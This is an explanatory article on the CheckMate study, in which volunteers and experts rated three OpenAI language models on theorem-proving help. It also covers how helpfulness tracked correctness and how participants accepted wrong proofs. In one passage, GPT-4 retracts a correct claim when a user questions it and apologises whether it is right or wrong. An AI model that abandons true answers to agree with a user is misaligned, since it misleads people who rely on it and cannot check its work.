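# The CheckMate study: how mathematicians rated language models for helpfulness and correctness

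## What was the CheckMate study, and how was it run?

CheckMate is a web platform on which a person works on a problem with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and then rates each of the model's responses. In April 2023, a team led from the University of Cambridge used it to study how well three language models could help people prove undergraduate-level theorems, and how the helpfulness of a response relates to its correctness. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, found that the two ratings rose and fell together, with notable exceptions. The Pearson correlation between them was r = 0.83, on a scale from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. They also found that some participants who doubted they could solve a problem alone rated wrong mathematics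 as completely correct.

That second finding is a case of overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers call it automation bias when people accept the output because a machine produced it.

Katie Collins explained the team's motive in the University of Cambridge's announcement, *New open-source platform allows users to evaluate performance of AI-powered chatbots*. She said some mathematicians thought language models could produce complex proofs unaided, while others thought them incapable of simple arithmetic. Collins expected the truth to lie somewhere in between and wanted a way to find out which tasks suit these models.

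### Static and interactive evaluation

In a static evaluation, researchers give a model a fixed set of questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. In an interactive evaluation, people ask the model their own questions and follow up on its answers, and researchers judge the model by these exchanges.

Results from static evaluations do not always carry over to interactive ones. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people use four models for five tasks, including crossword puzzles and summarising, and collected 1,015 sessions. In some cases, the model with the worst static scores did as well as the others, or better, when people worked with it. Lee and colleagues argued that evaluators should look at the whole exchange as well as the final output, and should ask users as well as outside judges. CheckMate follows both suggestions.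 It stores the interaction trace, the full sequence of queries and responses between one participant and one model on one problem, and that participant also does the rating.

The choice of rater matters most for correctness. In Lee and colleagues' framework, a third party measures accuracy, whereas CheckMate participants judged for themselves how mathematically sound each response was. No one else systematically graded the responses, though Collins and colleagues named such external grading as a sensible next step.

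The team chose informal theorem proving, which means writing proofs that mathematicians would accept in ordinary language mixed with symbols. Correctness is well defined for such proofs, but the usual automatic metrics cannot score them because they are written in prose. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare a text with a reference text by the words and phrases they share. A sound proof may take a different route from the reference and share little with it, while one wrong sign can ruin a proof that matches the reference almost word for word. Computers can check a proof written in a formal language, but in 2023 translating proofs into such a language was slow and expensive, so the study needed human readers. Mathematicians also tend to work by asking, objecting and trying again, which a test with a single question and a single answer cannot capture.

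### A session, step by step

Each participant first chose one of six topics: linear algebra, number theory, probability theory, algebra, topology or group theory. CheckMate then showed them a problem from that topic, and they rated from 0 to 6 how confident they were that they could solve it entirely on their own.

The participant then typed queries into a chat window, with the problem displayed above it, for up to 20 exchanges. The team gave no examples of what to ask because it wanted to see what people would do unprompted. The model received the problem only if the participant typed it in, which some participants missed despite the instructions. Participants did not know which model they were talking to.

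Participants ended the chat when they were satisfied, or dissatisfied enough to stop, and then rated each response separately for correctness and perceived helpfulness. They did the same with the two other models, in shuffled order and with a different problem for each. After all three chats, they saw the conversations again, still without the models' names, and ranked the models as mathematical assistants from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), with ties allowed. They could then start another round, up to nine problems in total.

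Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in the November preprint of *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, printed the labels that participants saw:

| Score | Confidence in solving the problem alone | Correctness of a response | Helpfulness of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Definitely could not | N/A: no mathematical information | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Very unlikely | Completely incorrect or nonsensical | Very harmful |
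| 2 | Unlikely | Multiple critical maths errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | May be able to | At least one critical error or multiple small errors | Unlikely to help, but unlikely to hurt |
| 4 | Likely | One or more minor errors, but otherwise mostly correct | Somewhat helpful |
| 5 | Very likely | One or two minor errors, but almost entirely correct | Very helpful |
| 6 | Definitely can | Completely correct | Definitely helpful |

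Both response scales run from 0 to 6, but a correctness rating of 0 marks a response with no mathematics in it, typically a reply to a greeting or a thank-you. Collins and colleagues dropped these responses from nearly all their calculations, so correctness grades run from 1 to 6 in practice. Helpfulness ratings use all seven points, with 3 as neutral and lower ratings for degrees of harm.

To rate perceived helpfulness, participants judged how far a response would help "someone" solve the problem. Those who already knew the solution had to answer as if they were undergraduates meeting the problem for the first time, so a professor's rating is a guess about what would help a student. The ratings don't measure whether people do the task better or faster with the assistant. Every participant worked with a model on every problem, so there is no unaided group to compare them with, and the released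 data contain no finished proofs to mark.

### Problems, models and participants

The 54 problems, nine for each topic, came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs. The team looked for short, self-contained statements and mixed famous theorems with ordinary exercises. One problem was to show that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean.

All three models came from OpenAI. The oldest, InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), follows written instructions but was not optimised for chat. The other two were ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 (gpt-4), which had been released only weeks earlier. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, to 0 and capped each response at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The cap sometimes cut responses short, as when a GPT-4 response about the rank of a matrix and its transpose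 stopped in the middle of its concluding sentence.

InstructGPT received a one-line standing instruction to help a professional mathematician solve a problem, and the two chat models received one describing them as assistants to a professional mathematician. For the helpfulness question, however, participants who knew the answer rated responses on behalf of a beginner. This mismatch could have lowered the ratings of terse, expert-level responses, but nobody has shown how much it affected the ratings.

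The survey ran from 7 to 24 April 2023. The authors recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts, the mailing list of Cambridge's mathematics department, a project on automated theorem proving, and the Zulip chat forum for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They also approached friends at several other universities and some machine learning students with a background in mathematics. People in these groups were probably more interested in computers and proof than mathematicians in general.

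Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in the June working paper of the same title, broke the 25 entries down by background:

| Self-declared background in mathematics | Entries |
|---|---|
| Current undergraduate | 4 |
| Undergraduate degree | 7 |
| Master's degree | 4 |
| PhD | 4 |
| Professor | 2 |
| No mathematics degree, and not enrolled for one | 4 |

Six of the entries came from daily users of AI chat systems and three from people who had never tried one. In its announcement, the university described the participants as 25 mathematicians, which is slightly inaccurate. The team stored no identifying information, to protect privacy, so one person could have made two entries. Four entries also came from people without a mathematics degree, though they had probably encountered some advanced mathematics.

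### What the study collected

The 25 entries yielded 261 interactions, each a query with its rated response. An entry covered 3.1 problems on average (standard deviation 2.2), so the typical volunteer did one round of three models and stopped. Slow loading, which participants complained about, may have been one reason. Participants sent each model 3.4 queries on average, and the longest conversation had 12 queries, below the limit of 20.

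The team released all of this as a dataset called MathConverse. According to the study's public code repository, *CheckMate*, each record contains the queries, the responses, both sets of ratings, and the participant's stated confidence, background and total time spent. That total includes time spent rating as well as chatting, so it doesn't measure how quickly participants solved the problems. The repository also contains a list of questions that the team wrote before collecting data and last edited on 6 April, the day before the survey opened. Analyses outside that list were exploratory.

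Four of the authors sorted the queries by type. More than 90 per cent of opening queries were of four kinds: a request for a definition, a general question about the mathematics involved, the whole problem pasted in, or a request for help with a single step. After the first response, participants began to correct the model and ask why it had done something. Those with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often broke it into parts.

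### How the participants ranked the models

There were fewer complete rankings than ratings because many volunteers did not finish a round. In one passage of the November preprint, Collins and colleagues count 16 entries with at least one full round, and in another they count 15 complete rankings. Five of the 15 rankings contain ties, including one in which the participant put all three models first.

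Participants ranked GPT-4 first most often and never last. Both chat models did better than InstructGPT. Reputation cannot explain the order, since participants did not know which model was which. The problems might explain part of it, though, because each participant used each model on a different problem, and a model had an advantage if its problem was easy. With only 15 rankings, shuffling may not have evened this out.

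The average correctness ratings are also less clear-cut than the ranking. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT in linear algebra (5.65 against 5.29), probability theory and topology. ChatGPT scored higher in algebra (4.56 against 3.71), group theory and number theory. Each average is based on two to seven problems, too few to determine which model was better at which branch of mathematics.

These models are now several generations old. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, as 9to5Mac recounts, and is due to shut down on 11 December 2026 under OpenAI's retirement schedule, which directs users to GPT-6 models. AI systems have also moved on to much harder mathematics. In June 2026, mathematicians gave a passing grade to AI answers on seven of the ten problems in a test called First Proof, as Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries,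 math has been a human endeavor*. The rankings describe the models as they were in April 2023, so the ratings are now more useful as evidence about how people judge what a model tells them.

### Two misstated problems

After the launch, the team learned that two of the 54 problem statements were wrong. They left them in as "canaries" to see whether participants or models would detect the errors.

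Two of the theorems in the study were misstated. Hurwitz's theorem says that for every irrational number ξ there are infinitely many fractions p/q in lowest terms with |ξ − p/q| < 1/(√5 q²). A copying error restricted p and q to positive integers, which makes the statement false whenever ξ is negative. The other theorem, which ProofWiki calls Tamref's Last Theorem, concerns whole-number solutions of nˣ + nʸ = nᶻ. ProofWiki's statement failed to exclude the trivial case n = 0.

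Participants' behaviour on the two canary problems did not differ significantly from their behaviour elsewhere. Experienced mathematicians tended to remember the correct theorem and fix the statement in their heads. Some participants typed only a theorem's name or described it in their own words, so the error never reached the model. When the error did reach the model on one problem, GPT-4 either pointed out the solution at n = 0 or said that it was looking for non-trivial solutions. On the other, Hurwitz's theorem, all three models accepted the false restriction and produced no good solution.

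### The expert case studies

Three experts also held longer, free-form conversations with GPT-4, chosen because it had performed best overall in the survey. William Hart, a number theorist, tried the model on number theory problems from ProofWiki. Wenda Li, a computer scientist who specialises in formal mathematics, altered known problems to see whether the model had merely memorised their solutions. Timothy Gowers, a professor of mathematics and Fields Medallist, looked for the boundary between problems that were easy for the model and those that were hard.

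The three experts wrote commentaries and did not use the rating scales, so the correlation does not include their conversations. All three also co-wrote the paper. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that each expert's expectations of the model may have affected which prompts they chose and how they interpreted the responses.

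## Did helpfulness ratings follow correctness ratings?

Helpfulness ratings mostly followed correctness ratings. Participants usually gave a response high marks for both or low marks for both, and Collins and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of r = 0.83 over all interactions. They call the ratings "highly correlated" but add that the two "can diverge", and they used nearly the same words in slides for a talk in September 2023. People who cite the study as showing that helpfulness did not track correctness are generalizing from the exceptions.

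The square of r is the share of the variance, or spread, in helpfulness that the best straight line accounts for. Here r² is about 0.69, so the line leaves about 31 per cent of the variance unexplained.

When Collins and colleagues split the ratings by participants' background in the June working paper, the standard deviation of helpfulness within each group was between 1.4 and 2.0 points. With r = 0.83, helpfulness ratings would typically differ from those predicted by correctness by a little over half of that, or roughly one point on the seven-point scale. Most responses therefore got about the helpfulness rating that their correctness rating would suggest, but some could have been two or three points off.

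### Wrong but helpful

One participant asked GPT-4 how to show that a linear transformation and its transpose have the same rank and nullity. The rank of a transformation is the dimension of its set of outputs, and the nullity is the dimension of the set of inputs it sends to zero. The participant rated the response 2 for correctness (multiple critical errors) and 4 for helpfulness (somewhat helpful).

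GPT-4 was right to start from the Rank-Nullity Theorem, by which rank and nullity add up to the dimension of the input space. Both spaces in the question have dimension n, so if the ranks are equal, the nullities are too. But GPT-4 gave a wrong reason for the ranks being equal. It claimed that the two transformations have the same column space, meaning the same set of outputs, which isn't always true. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) only has outputs along the first axis, while its transpose only has outputs along the second. Both sets of outputs have dimension 1, but the participant needed a reason why the dimensions are always equal.

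A student could still discard the bad step, keep the theorem and the plan, and have only one gap to fill. Collins and colleagues saw similarly useful plans with faulty steps in the expert conversations. William Hart asked GPT-4 several times to show that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no whole-number solutions with n and m greater than 1. He thought its overall strategy was good each time, but each attempt contained a different algebraic mistake.

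They also cite an answer to one of Timothy Gowers's questions as incorrect but helpful. Gowers asked whether there is a positive whole number n such that n + k is divisible by k for every k from 1 to 100. Since k divides itself, n + k is divisible by k exactly when n is, so any common multiple of the numbers from 1 to 100 works. GPT-4 first answered no and offered false proofs. After Gowers steered it with easier questions, it proposed the least common multiple minus 1.

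The same problem with k running only up to 4 shows how close this was to correct. The least common multiple of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 12, and 13, 14, 15 and 16 are divisible by 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, so n = 12 works. Subtracting 1 gives n = 11, which fails at k = 2 because 11 + 2 = 13 is odd.

GPT-4's argument would have been correct without the subtraction, so the rest of it was useful, but only to a reader who could spot and fix the mistake. When Gowers objected that its number was odd, GPT-4 concluded that no such n existed, and it later returned to the same wrong answer. When Gowers asked whether the plain least common multiple would work better, it at first said no. Gowers called this a rut. No participant rated the conversation.

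### Correct but unhelpful

Participants also gave some responses 6 for correctness and only 3 for helpfulness. Collins and colleagues call such responses moderately helpful, but the label that participants saw for a 3 meant that the response was unlikely to help and unlikely to hurt.

The paper illustrates this with GPT-4's reply to a participant who asked how to go about "finding such polynomial". The reply lists four steps: work out the degree, look for known roots, use any other information such as a point on the graph, and write the result in standard form. It ends with a request for more details. Collins and colleagues blame the reply's length, but its vagueness seems at least as much of a problem, since a shorter version of the same steps would not have helped anyone prove a theorem either.

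Gowers's complaint was more purely about length. When he asked for a graph with eight vertices, each joined to three others, GPT-4 would typically list every vertex and every edge, then name each vertex's neighbours and state that there were three. Such checks are correct, but a mathematician has to read through them to find the part that matters.

About a month after the survey, the team asked some participants whether any response had been correct but unhelpful. Collins and colleagues print four answers in the November preprint:

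- One participant said "not really", but complained that some models recited facts about the topic instead of answering the question. The length limit could then cut off the actual answer.
- Another remembered a problem about B-algebras, for which ProofWiki has an unusual definition. The model gave a definition that was probably mostly correct but did not fit the problem, so the participant had to look it up on ProofWiki.
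- A third praised the models' recall of definitions and found their suggestions for proofs sound but not very helpful.
- A fourth asked for hints and got poor ones. A step-by-step solution was more helpful, but this participant worried that it would leave a student nothing to think about.

The last answer shows a weakness in the helpfulness question. Participants rated how much a response would help someone solve the problem, so a complete solution could get the highest rating even if a student learned little from it.

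The CheckMate paper also cites another of Gowers's conversations as an example of a correct but unhelpful answer, though it fits less well. Gowers asked whether the rational numbers can be paired off with the dyadic rationals, the fractions whose denominator is a power of 2, so that the order stays the same. They can, but GPT-4 repeatedly tried to prove that they cannot. Gowers then asked about back-and-forth arguments, the standard way to build such a pairing. GPT-4 correctly explained that they prove a theorem of Cantor's, but did not say that his question was a special case of that theorem. It sketched a convincing proof only after further criticism. The correct statement was of little use for most of the conversation, but much of what else GPT-4 said was wrong.

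### Ratings by type of query

Requests for definitions scored well for both helpfulness and correctness. In the working paper, Collins and colleagues identified these requests by searching the queries for phrases such as "define" and "what is". After sorting all the queries by hand, they again found that the models were good at definitions, and also that the models struggled when participants corrected them. GPT-4 received the top helpfulness rating for its response to one request for the intuition behind the weak law of large numbers, which concerns how averages settle near the true mean as a sample grows.

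People correct a model only after it has made a mistake, which is more likely on a hard problem, whereas they can ask for a definition at any time. The ratings therefore don't show that correcting a model made its answers worse.

### Ratings over a conversation

Some participants corrected a model several times in a row, and each time it apologised and then gave another answer without the correction. Collins and colleagues call these episodes "frustration cycles". In general, both ratings fell as conversations went on. Frustration cycles probably explain some of the fall. Some of it may also have occurred because people who got a good answer straight away could leave, so the later averages came increasingly from conversations that were going badly. Very few conversations lasted nine queries or more.

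Participants tended to stop after a response they rated above 4 on both scales or below 2 on both. They seem to have stopped when they either had what they needed or had given up. However, they entered the ratings only after ending the chat, so satisfaction or annoyance at the end may have influenced both ratings. Some stopped for other reasons. One participant gave each model three queries in the first round to be fair, and another had seen enough to judge what the model could do.

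### Average ratings by topic

The November preprint gives 18 pairs of average helpfulness and correctness ratings, one for each of the three models in each of the six topics. Average helpfulness is higher than average correctness in only two pairs: InstructGPT on group theory (1.85 against 1.77) and GPT-4 on number theory (3.54 against 3.15). Across all 18 pairs, helpfulness averages about half a point lower than correctness.

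That half-point difference means little because the two scales have different labels. The averages moved together, which is more informative. On both scales, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got their highest ratings on linear algebra, and InstructGPT got its lowest on group theory.

### How much weight the correlation can bear

The same person gave both ratings, and CheckMate showed the two questions on the same page. Someone with a good overall impression of a response may have rated it higher on both scales, which psychologists call a halo effect. The correlation therefore measures how well a person's two opinions agree, not whether the correctness ratings were accurate.

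Pooling the models could also have raised r. Suppose a weak model receives four pairs of correctness and helpfulness ratings, (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and a strong model receives (5, 5), (5, 6), (6, 5) and (6, 6). Within each model, r is 0. Across all eight pairs, r is 0.94, because one model is better than the other. In the real ratings, Collins and colleagues found a positive correlation for each model. But the 0.83 covers all three models together, so some of it may come from the gap in ratings between InstructGPT and the two chat models.

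Mixing harsh and generous raters also tends to raise the pooled correlation. In the working paper, current undergraduates gave the lowest average ratings on both scales (3.10 for correctness and 2.67 for helpfulness), while participants with a master's degree gave much higher ones (4.67 and 4.09). Collins and colleagues suggest that students who are just learning to write rigorous proofs may demand more detail, but they add that the groups are too small for firm conclusions.

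The authors give no margin of error for r. A rough 95 per cent interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For r = 0.83, z is about 1.19, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent observations. The interval is z plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back into correlations:

| What counts as one observation | n | Interval for z | Interval for r |
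|---|---|---|---|
| Each interaction | 261 | 1.19 ± 0.12 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Each entry | 25 | 1.19 ± 0.42 | 0.65 to 0.92 |

The narrow interval understates the uncertainty, because each entry contributed about ten interactions on average, all on one topic and judged by one person's standards. The wide interval probably overstates it, because a person's ratings of ten responses contain more information than a single rating. Even r = 0.65 would be a clear positive relationship, though a straight line would then account for only about 42 per cent of the variance.

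Leaving out the responses rated 0 for correctness probably raised r a little, but it was the right decision. Otherwise, replies to a thank-you would have counted as the worst mathematics in the dataset, often with a neutral helpfulness rating. The calculation also treats every step on a scale as equal, which is doubtful because the labels for 4 and 5 on the correctness scale, "one or more minor errors" and "one or two minor errors", mean almost the same thing.

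Collins and colleagues do not say how many responses were exceptions, with helpfulness and correctness ratings that diverged. They plot the ratings and discuss a few examples, so a reader cannot tell from the paper whether 5 responses or 50 were wrong but helpful. Anyone could count them in the public dataset after deciding how far apart two ratings must be to diverge.

The correlation also doesn't show which rating influenced the other. Collins and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they conclude that a useful mathematical assistant needs to be consistently correct. That is plausible, but the correlation of r = 0.83 could also have arisen if some participants judged a response correct because they found it helpful.

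### The earlier NaturalProver study

Collins and colleagues say their correlation supports an earlier finding about machine-written proofs. In *NaturalProver*, Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in CheckMate, on proofs from ProofWiki. They also gave some versions the titles of relevant theorems and definitions, called references.

Fifteen mathematics students at the University of Washington judged the results. They saw the theorem and a known proof first, which made errors easier to spot than in CheckMate. They then marked whether each generated step was correct and whether it was useful, and rated the whole proof from 0 to 5 for correctness and usefulness. A proof needed at least 4 to count as correct but only 3 to count as useful.

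| Version of GPT-3 | Useful steps | Correct steps | Useful proofs | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No references | 26% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| References found by a search model | 42% | 34% | 32% | 24% |
| References from the known proof | 40% | 26% | 35% | 24% |
| References from the known proof, with a search that favoured proofs using them | 47% | 35% | 45% | 32% |

For whole proofs, the percentages rated useful and correct broadly rose together, and more proofs were useful than correct in every version. The lower threshold for usefulness widens that gap but cannot fully explain the difference between usefulness and correctness, because single steps had no such threshold and every version with references still produced more useful steps than correct ones. When Welleck and colleagues gave a model the correct beginning of a proof and asked only for the next step, 51 per cent of the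 suggestions were useful and 43 per cent were correct.

The researchers had expected some incorrect steps to help, for example by hinting at which theorem to use. In one generated proof that −1 is less than 0, the model cited a rule that gives −0 > −1 instead. The student rating it marked the step as incorrect but useful because it needed only a small repair.

The results for steps give weaker evidence that usefulness follows correctness. Giving the model references from the known proof raised the share of useful steps from 26 to 40 per cent, while the share of correct steps fell slightly, from 28 to 26 per cent. These percentages describe whole groups of steps, so they do not show how often the same step was both correct and useful. Collins and colleagues call the two qualities "intimately related" for both steps and full proofs, but the results for full proofs support this much better.

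## Could participants tell when an answer was wrong?

Participants could not always tell when an answer was wrong, and the study cannot show how often they failed. Collins and colleagues found instances in which a participant rated a wrong response "completely correct" after rating their confidence in solving the problem alone at 3 ("may be able to") or lower. They list this among their three key findings but don't say how many instances they found.

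### Wrong responses rated completely correct

Collins and colleagues print three such responses in an appendix to the June working paper, each with a correction by William Hart.

The first participant asked whether a polynomial f of degree n can have n + 1 roots when its coefficients are whole numbers modulo a prime p. The response gave the correct answer, no, but with a faulty proof. According to that proof, if f had n + 1 roots, the product g(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − aₙ₊₁) would also have degree n, would be zero everywhere and would therefore be identical to f. Hart pointed out that g has degree n + 1 and could not follow why f and g should be identical. A correct proof uses the same g. Each root of f contributes one factor, so g would have to divide f, which is impossible because g has the higher degree. A reader who half remembered the correct proof could easily mistake the response's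 proof for it.

Hart also objected that a polynomial of degree n cannot be identically zero. That is true of the polynomial as an expression, but modulo p, xᵖ − x equals 0 at every point.

The second participant asked for a proof that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions in natural numbers with n and m greater than 1. The response stated that a must be odd, so it wrote a as 2k + 1 and expanded (2k + 1)ⁿ. It then stated that every term after the first is divisible by 4, so aⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Then 1 + aⁿ would leave remainder 2, but 2ᵐ is a multiple of 4. However, the second term is 2kn, and Hart objected that only the terms after it are obviously divisible by 4. For example, if a = 3 and n = 3, then aⁿ is 27, which leaves remainder 3.

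The third asked whether the term "Hermitian matrix" makes sense in abstract linear algebra. The response was yes, but it described such a matrix as equal to its transpose. A Hermitian matrix equals its *conjugate* transpose, which is formed by swapping rows with columns and reversing the sign of every imaginary part. The matrix with rows (1, i) and (−i, 1) is Hermitian, but its transpose has rows (1, −i) and (i, 1). Hart called the rest of the response poorly explained.

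The working paper's fourth example is about the minimal polynomial of a matrix A, which is the polynomial of least degree that gives the zero matrix when A replaces x. The response started from a polynomial p with p(A) = 0 and took the polynomial of least degree that divides p, without requiring that this divisor also give zero at A. If A is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, then p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) gives zero at A, but its divisor x − 1 does not. Collins and colleagues remark that people make this mistake too.

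In all four cases the short answer was right, or the theorem was true, and the mistake was in the explanation. The study's design makes this likely because, apart from the two misprints, every problem asked for a proof of something true. Participants had to check the steps of a proof, since they could not catch a bad one by noticing an absurd conclusion.

### How a wrong proof can look right

Hart gave GPT-4 the same equation, 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ, and got a different mistake. GPT-4 again wrote a as 2k + 1 and expanded:

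aⁿ = (2k + 1)ⁿ = 1 + 2kn + 4s

Here 4s stands for all the remaining terms, which are divisible by 4. The next step is to add 1 to both sides and set the result equal to 2ᵐ, but GPT-4 set the expression equal to 2ᵐ without adding the 1.

| Step | GPT-4's version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute for aⁿ in 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ | 1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ | 2 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ |
| Rearrange | 2kn = 2ᵐ − 1 − 4s | 2kn = 2ᵐ − 2 − 4s |
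| What follows | An even number equals an odd one | k and n are both odd |

GPT-4's reply stopped at the second line, but a reader can supply the third. In GPT-4's version, the third line is a contradiction, which is how a proof of this kind should end. The correct version contains no contradiction and only rules out the cases in which k or n is even, so the proof still has to deal with the remaining cases.

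Collins and colleagues call the faulty line a "beguiling step" that a person might overlook. One reason is that the line looks right. Both it and the original equation start with "1 +", but the 1 in GPT-4's line comes from the expansion of aⁿ. Someone who agrees with the plan and expects a contradiction between an odd number and an even one has little reason to count the 1s. Trying a = 3 and n = 3 exposes the mistake. GPT-4's left-hand side is then 27, which is odd and so cannot be a power of 2, but the true value of 1 + aⁿ is 28, which the argument doesn't cover.

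The participant's response and Hart's both fail when k and n are odd, and that case needs another idea. For odd n, 1 + aⁿ factors as (1 + a)(1 − a + a² − … + aⁿ⁻¹). The second factor is a sum of an odd number of odd terms, so it is odd, and the only odd factor of a power of 2 is 1. The second factor must therefore be 1, which gives aⁿ = a, hence a = 1 and m = 1, which the problem excludes. The slip therefore hid a gap in the proof that correcting the arithmetic would not fill.

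Timothy Gowers produced a similar failure on purpose. He first asked GPT-4 for the integral of x³ cos x from −1 to 1. After a long calculation and some help, it reached the right answer, 0. When he asked for a shorter argument, it correctly replied that the function is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), so the areas on either side of 0 cancel.

Gowers then asked for the integral of x² − 1/3 over the same interval, which is also 0. When he asked for a simple reason, GPT-4 again said that the function was odd and gave a proof. But x² − 1/3 is even. It equals 2/3 at both 1 and −1, for example. The integral is 0 because the average of x² between −1 and 1 is 1/3. Gowers thought the mistake fitted the view that language models reproduce the look of a mathematical argument without understanding it, since oddness is nearly always the right answer to that question. A student who checked only the value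 of the integral would have found it correct and might have trusted the reason too.

### Asking the model to check itself

Hart asked GPT-4 to look for errors in its proof. It apologised, agreed that there were some and started again. This time it claimed that 2kn is divisible by 4, the same mistake as in the participant's session. A few lines later it added a 1 by mistake, writing 1 + aⁿ = 1 + 8t where its own equations gave 1 + aⁿ = 8t. Its first attempt had dropped a 1. The second attempt ended with a supposed contradiction and the conclusion that no solutions exist.

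GPT-4 changed a correct answer to a wrong one when Wenda Li questioned it. Li was substituting particular values for k in Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result of probability theory that holds for positive k. GPT-4 handled k = (√2 − 2)² correctly. Li then asked whether it was sure that this number was greater than 0. The number is about 0.34, but GPT-4 apologised and said that it was equal to 0. When Li asked why its earlier statement was wrong, GPT-4 went back to the right answer.

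Collins and colleagues suggest that the cause may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people's judgements of a model's responses shape its later behaviour. If that training mostly treats the human as right, the model may learn to abandon a true statement when someone questions it. They did not test this hypothesis.

GPT-4 apologised both when it was wrong and when it was right, so participants could not tell from an apology whether it had made a mistake. Li's second question recovered the correct answer, but Li already knew it. Someone who did not would have had to choose between two conflicting statements.

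### How participants checked

A month after the survey, the team also asked participants whether they had ever been unsure if a response was correct, and what they had done about it. Collins and colleagues print four replies.

One participant looked up facts and proofs, mainly to keep their own incorrect assertions out of a scientific study. People using a chatbot for their own work don't have that motive, so they may check less than the participants did.

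Another participant admitted to being "often too lazy" to check a long proof. They could be careful about definitions but saw no way to be certain of them, and had tried not to consult outside sources much. They also described being misled on a problem about approximating numbers by fractions, probably Hurwitz's theorem. The model suggested continued fractions, a standard method that produces a sequence of better and better approximations. The usual bound on their error was too weak, so the participant asked for a sharper one. The model provided one, and the participant realised only in the final review of the exchange that it was false.

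Hart's conversation about Hurwitz's theorem shows how such a bound can seem convincing. GPT-4 correctly stated that the error of each approximation is less than 1/(qₙqₙ₊₁), where qₙ and qₙ₊₁ are successive denominators. The theorem would follow if qₙ₊₁ were more than √5 (about 2.24) times qₙ infinitely often, which GPT-4 asserted without proof. This never happens for the golden ratio, because its denominators are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, and none of them is more than twice the one before. The theorem still holds for the golden ratio, but its proof needs a finer estimate.

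The participant's story also shows that the ratings, even when accurate, may not reveal that a person relied on a wrong answer while working. Because participants gave their ratings after the chat, someone could believe a false statement for most of a conversation, spot it on rereading and give it a low mark.

A third participant treated responses as hints to confirm in textbooks and peer-reviewed papers, or asked the same question from several angles. The fourth said correctness was clear most of the time, but long responses were hard to check, especially when a mistake came near the beginning. This participant compared the task to marking students' homework, which is easy when everything is right or everything is wrong and harder when valid arguments are mixed with faulty ones. Hart's example is the harder kind, with several correct steps before and after the lost 1.

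### Were unsure participants easier to fool?

The University of Cambridge announced on 4 June 2024 that participants with less confidence in their own abilities were "more likely" to rate incorrect responses as correct, and that the acceptance of wrong answers was most notable with models optimised for chat. Both statements are plausible, but they go further than the paper, whose text reports instances and gives no rates for either comparison.

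To show that unsure participants were more likely to accept errors, someone would have to find all the wrong responses and compare how often unsure and confident participants rated them correct. Examples from one group are not enough. If unsure participants had accepted 3 of 30 wrong responses and confident participants 3 of 10, the printed examples could be the same, but the university's statement would be false.

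The comparison between models has the same problem. Two of the three models were optimised for chat, so they probably gave more of the responses and had more chances to fool someone. They also got better ratings than InstructGPT, which may mean that they made fewer mistakes or that their mistakes were harder to see. In the announcement, Albert Jiang, one of the lead authors, favoured something like the second explanation, saying that the models' language is so natural and seemingly correct that people are easily fooled. The printed examples do not name the models that produced them.

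The confidence question is also an imperfect measure of whether someone could check a response. It asked about solving the problem, and many people can follow a proof they could not have found. Conversely, a participant might know how to approach the problem but be unsure of a definition. Collins and colleagues count a score of 3 as low confidence, although it is the middle of the scale.

There is no simple pattern by mathematical background either. In the June working paper, Collins and colleagues described participants with less expertise as "harsher critics", a remark they left out of the November version. That description fits the current undergraduates, who gave the lowest average ratings, but not the people with no mathematics degree, who rated correctness higher on average than those with an undergraduate degree (4.0 versus 3.76). Harsh raters are also not necessarily accurate, since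 they may mark down sound proofs along with faulty ones.

These cases count as overreliance in the sense that people accepted wrong mathematics as right. It is less clear whether they show automation bias, a risk Collins and colleagues warn about. The participants may have accepted the errors because they lacked the knowledge to find them or did not want to read a long proof closely, and either could happen with a proof in a textbook. Researchers could test for automation bias by giving people the same flawed proofs and telling half the group that a person had written them.

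### What this does to the correlation

Undetected errors also affect the first key finding, that helpfulness and correctness ratings mostly agreed (r = 0.83). Participants gave both ratings, so someone who missed a mistake may well have rated the response high on both, which would then count as agreement.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that one participant rates four responses and an expert later grades them on the same correctness scale:

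| Response | Expert's grade | Participant's correctness rating | Perceived helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The participant missed the errors in response D. The correlation between the participant's ratings of helpfulness and correctness is 0.97, but the correlation between helpfulness and the expert's grade is only 0.46. If the participant had spotted the errors and rated D 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness, the correlation between the two ratings would have been 0.85, so missing the errors made helpfulness and correctness look more closely related.

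The study counts a response as wrong but helpful only if the participant noticed its mistakes. If the participant missed them, the response appears in the data as correct and helpful, so the study probably undercounts wrong but helpful responses. Participants can also make the opposite error, misreading a sound proof as nonsense and rating it low on both scales.

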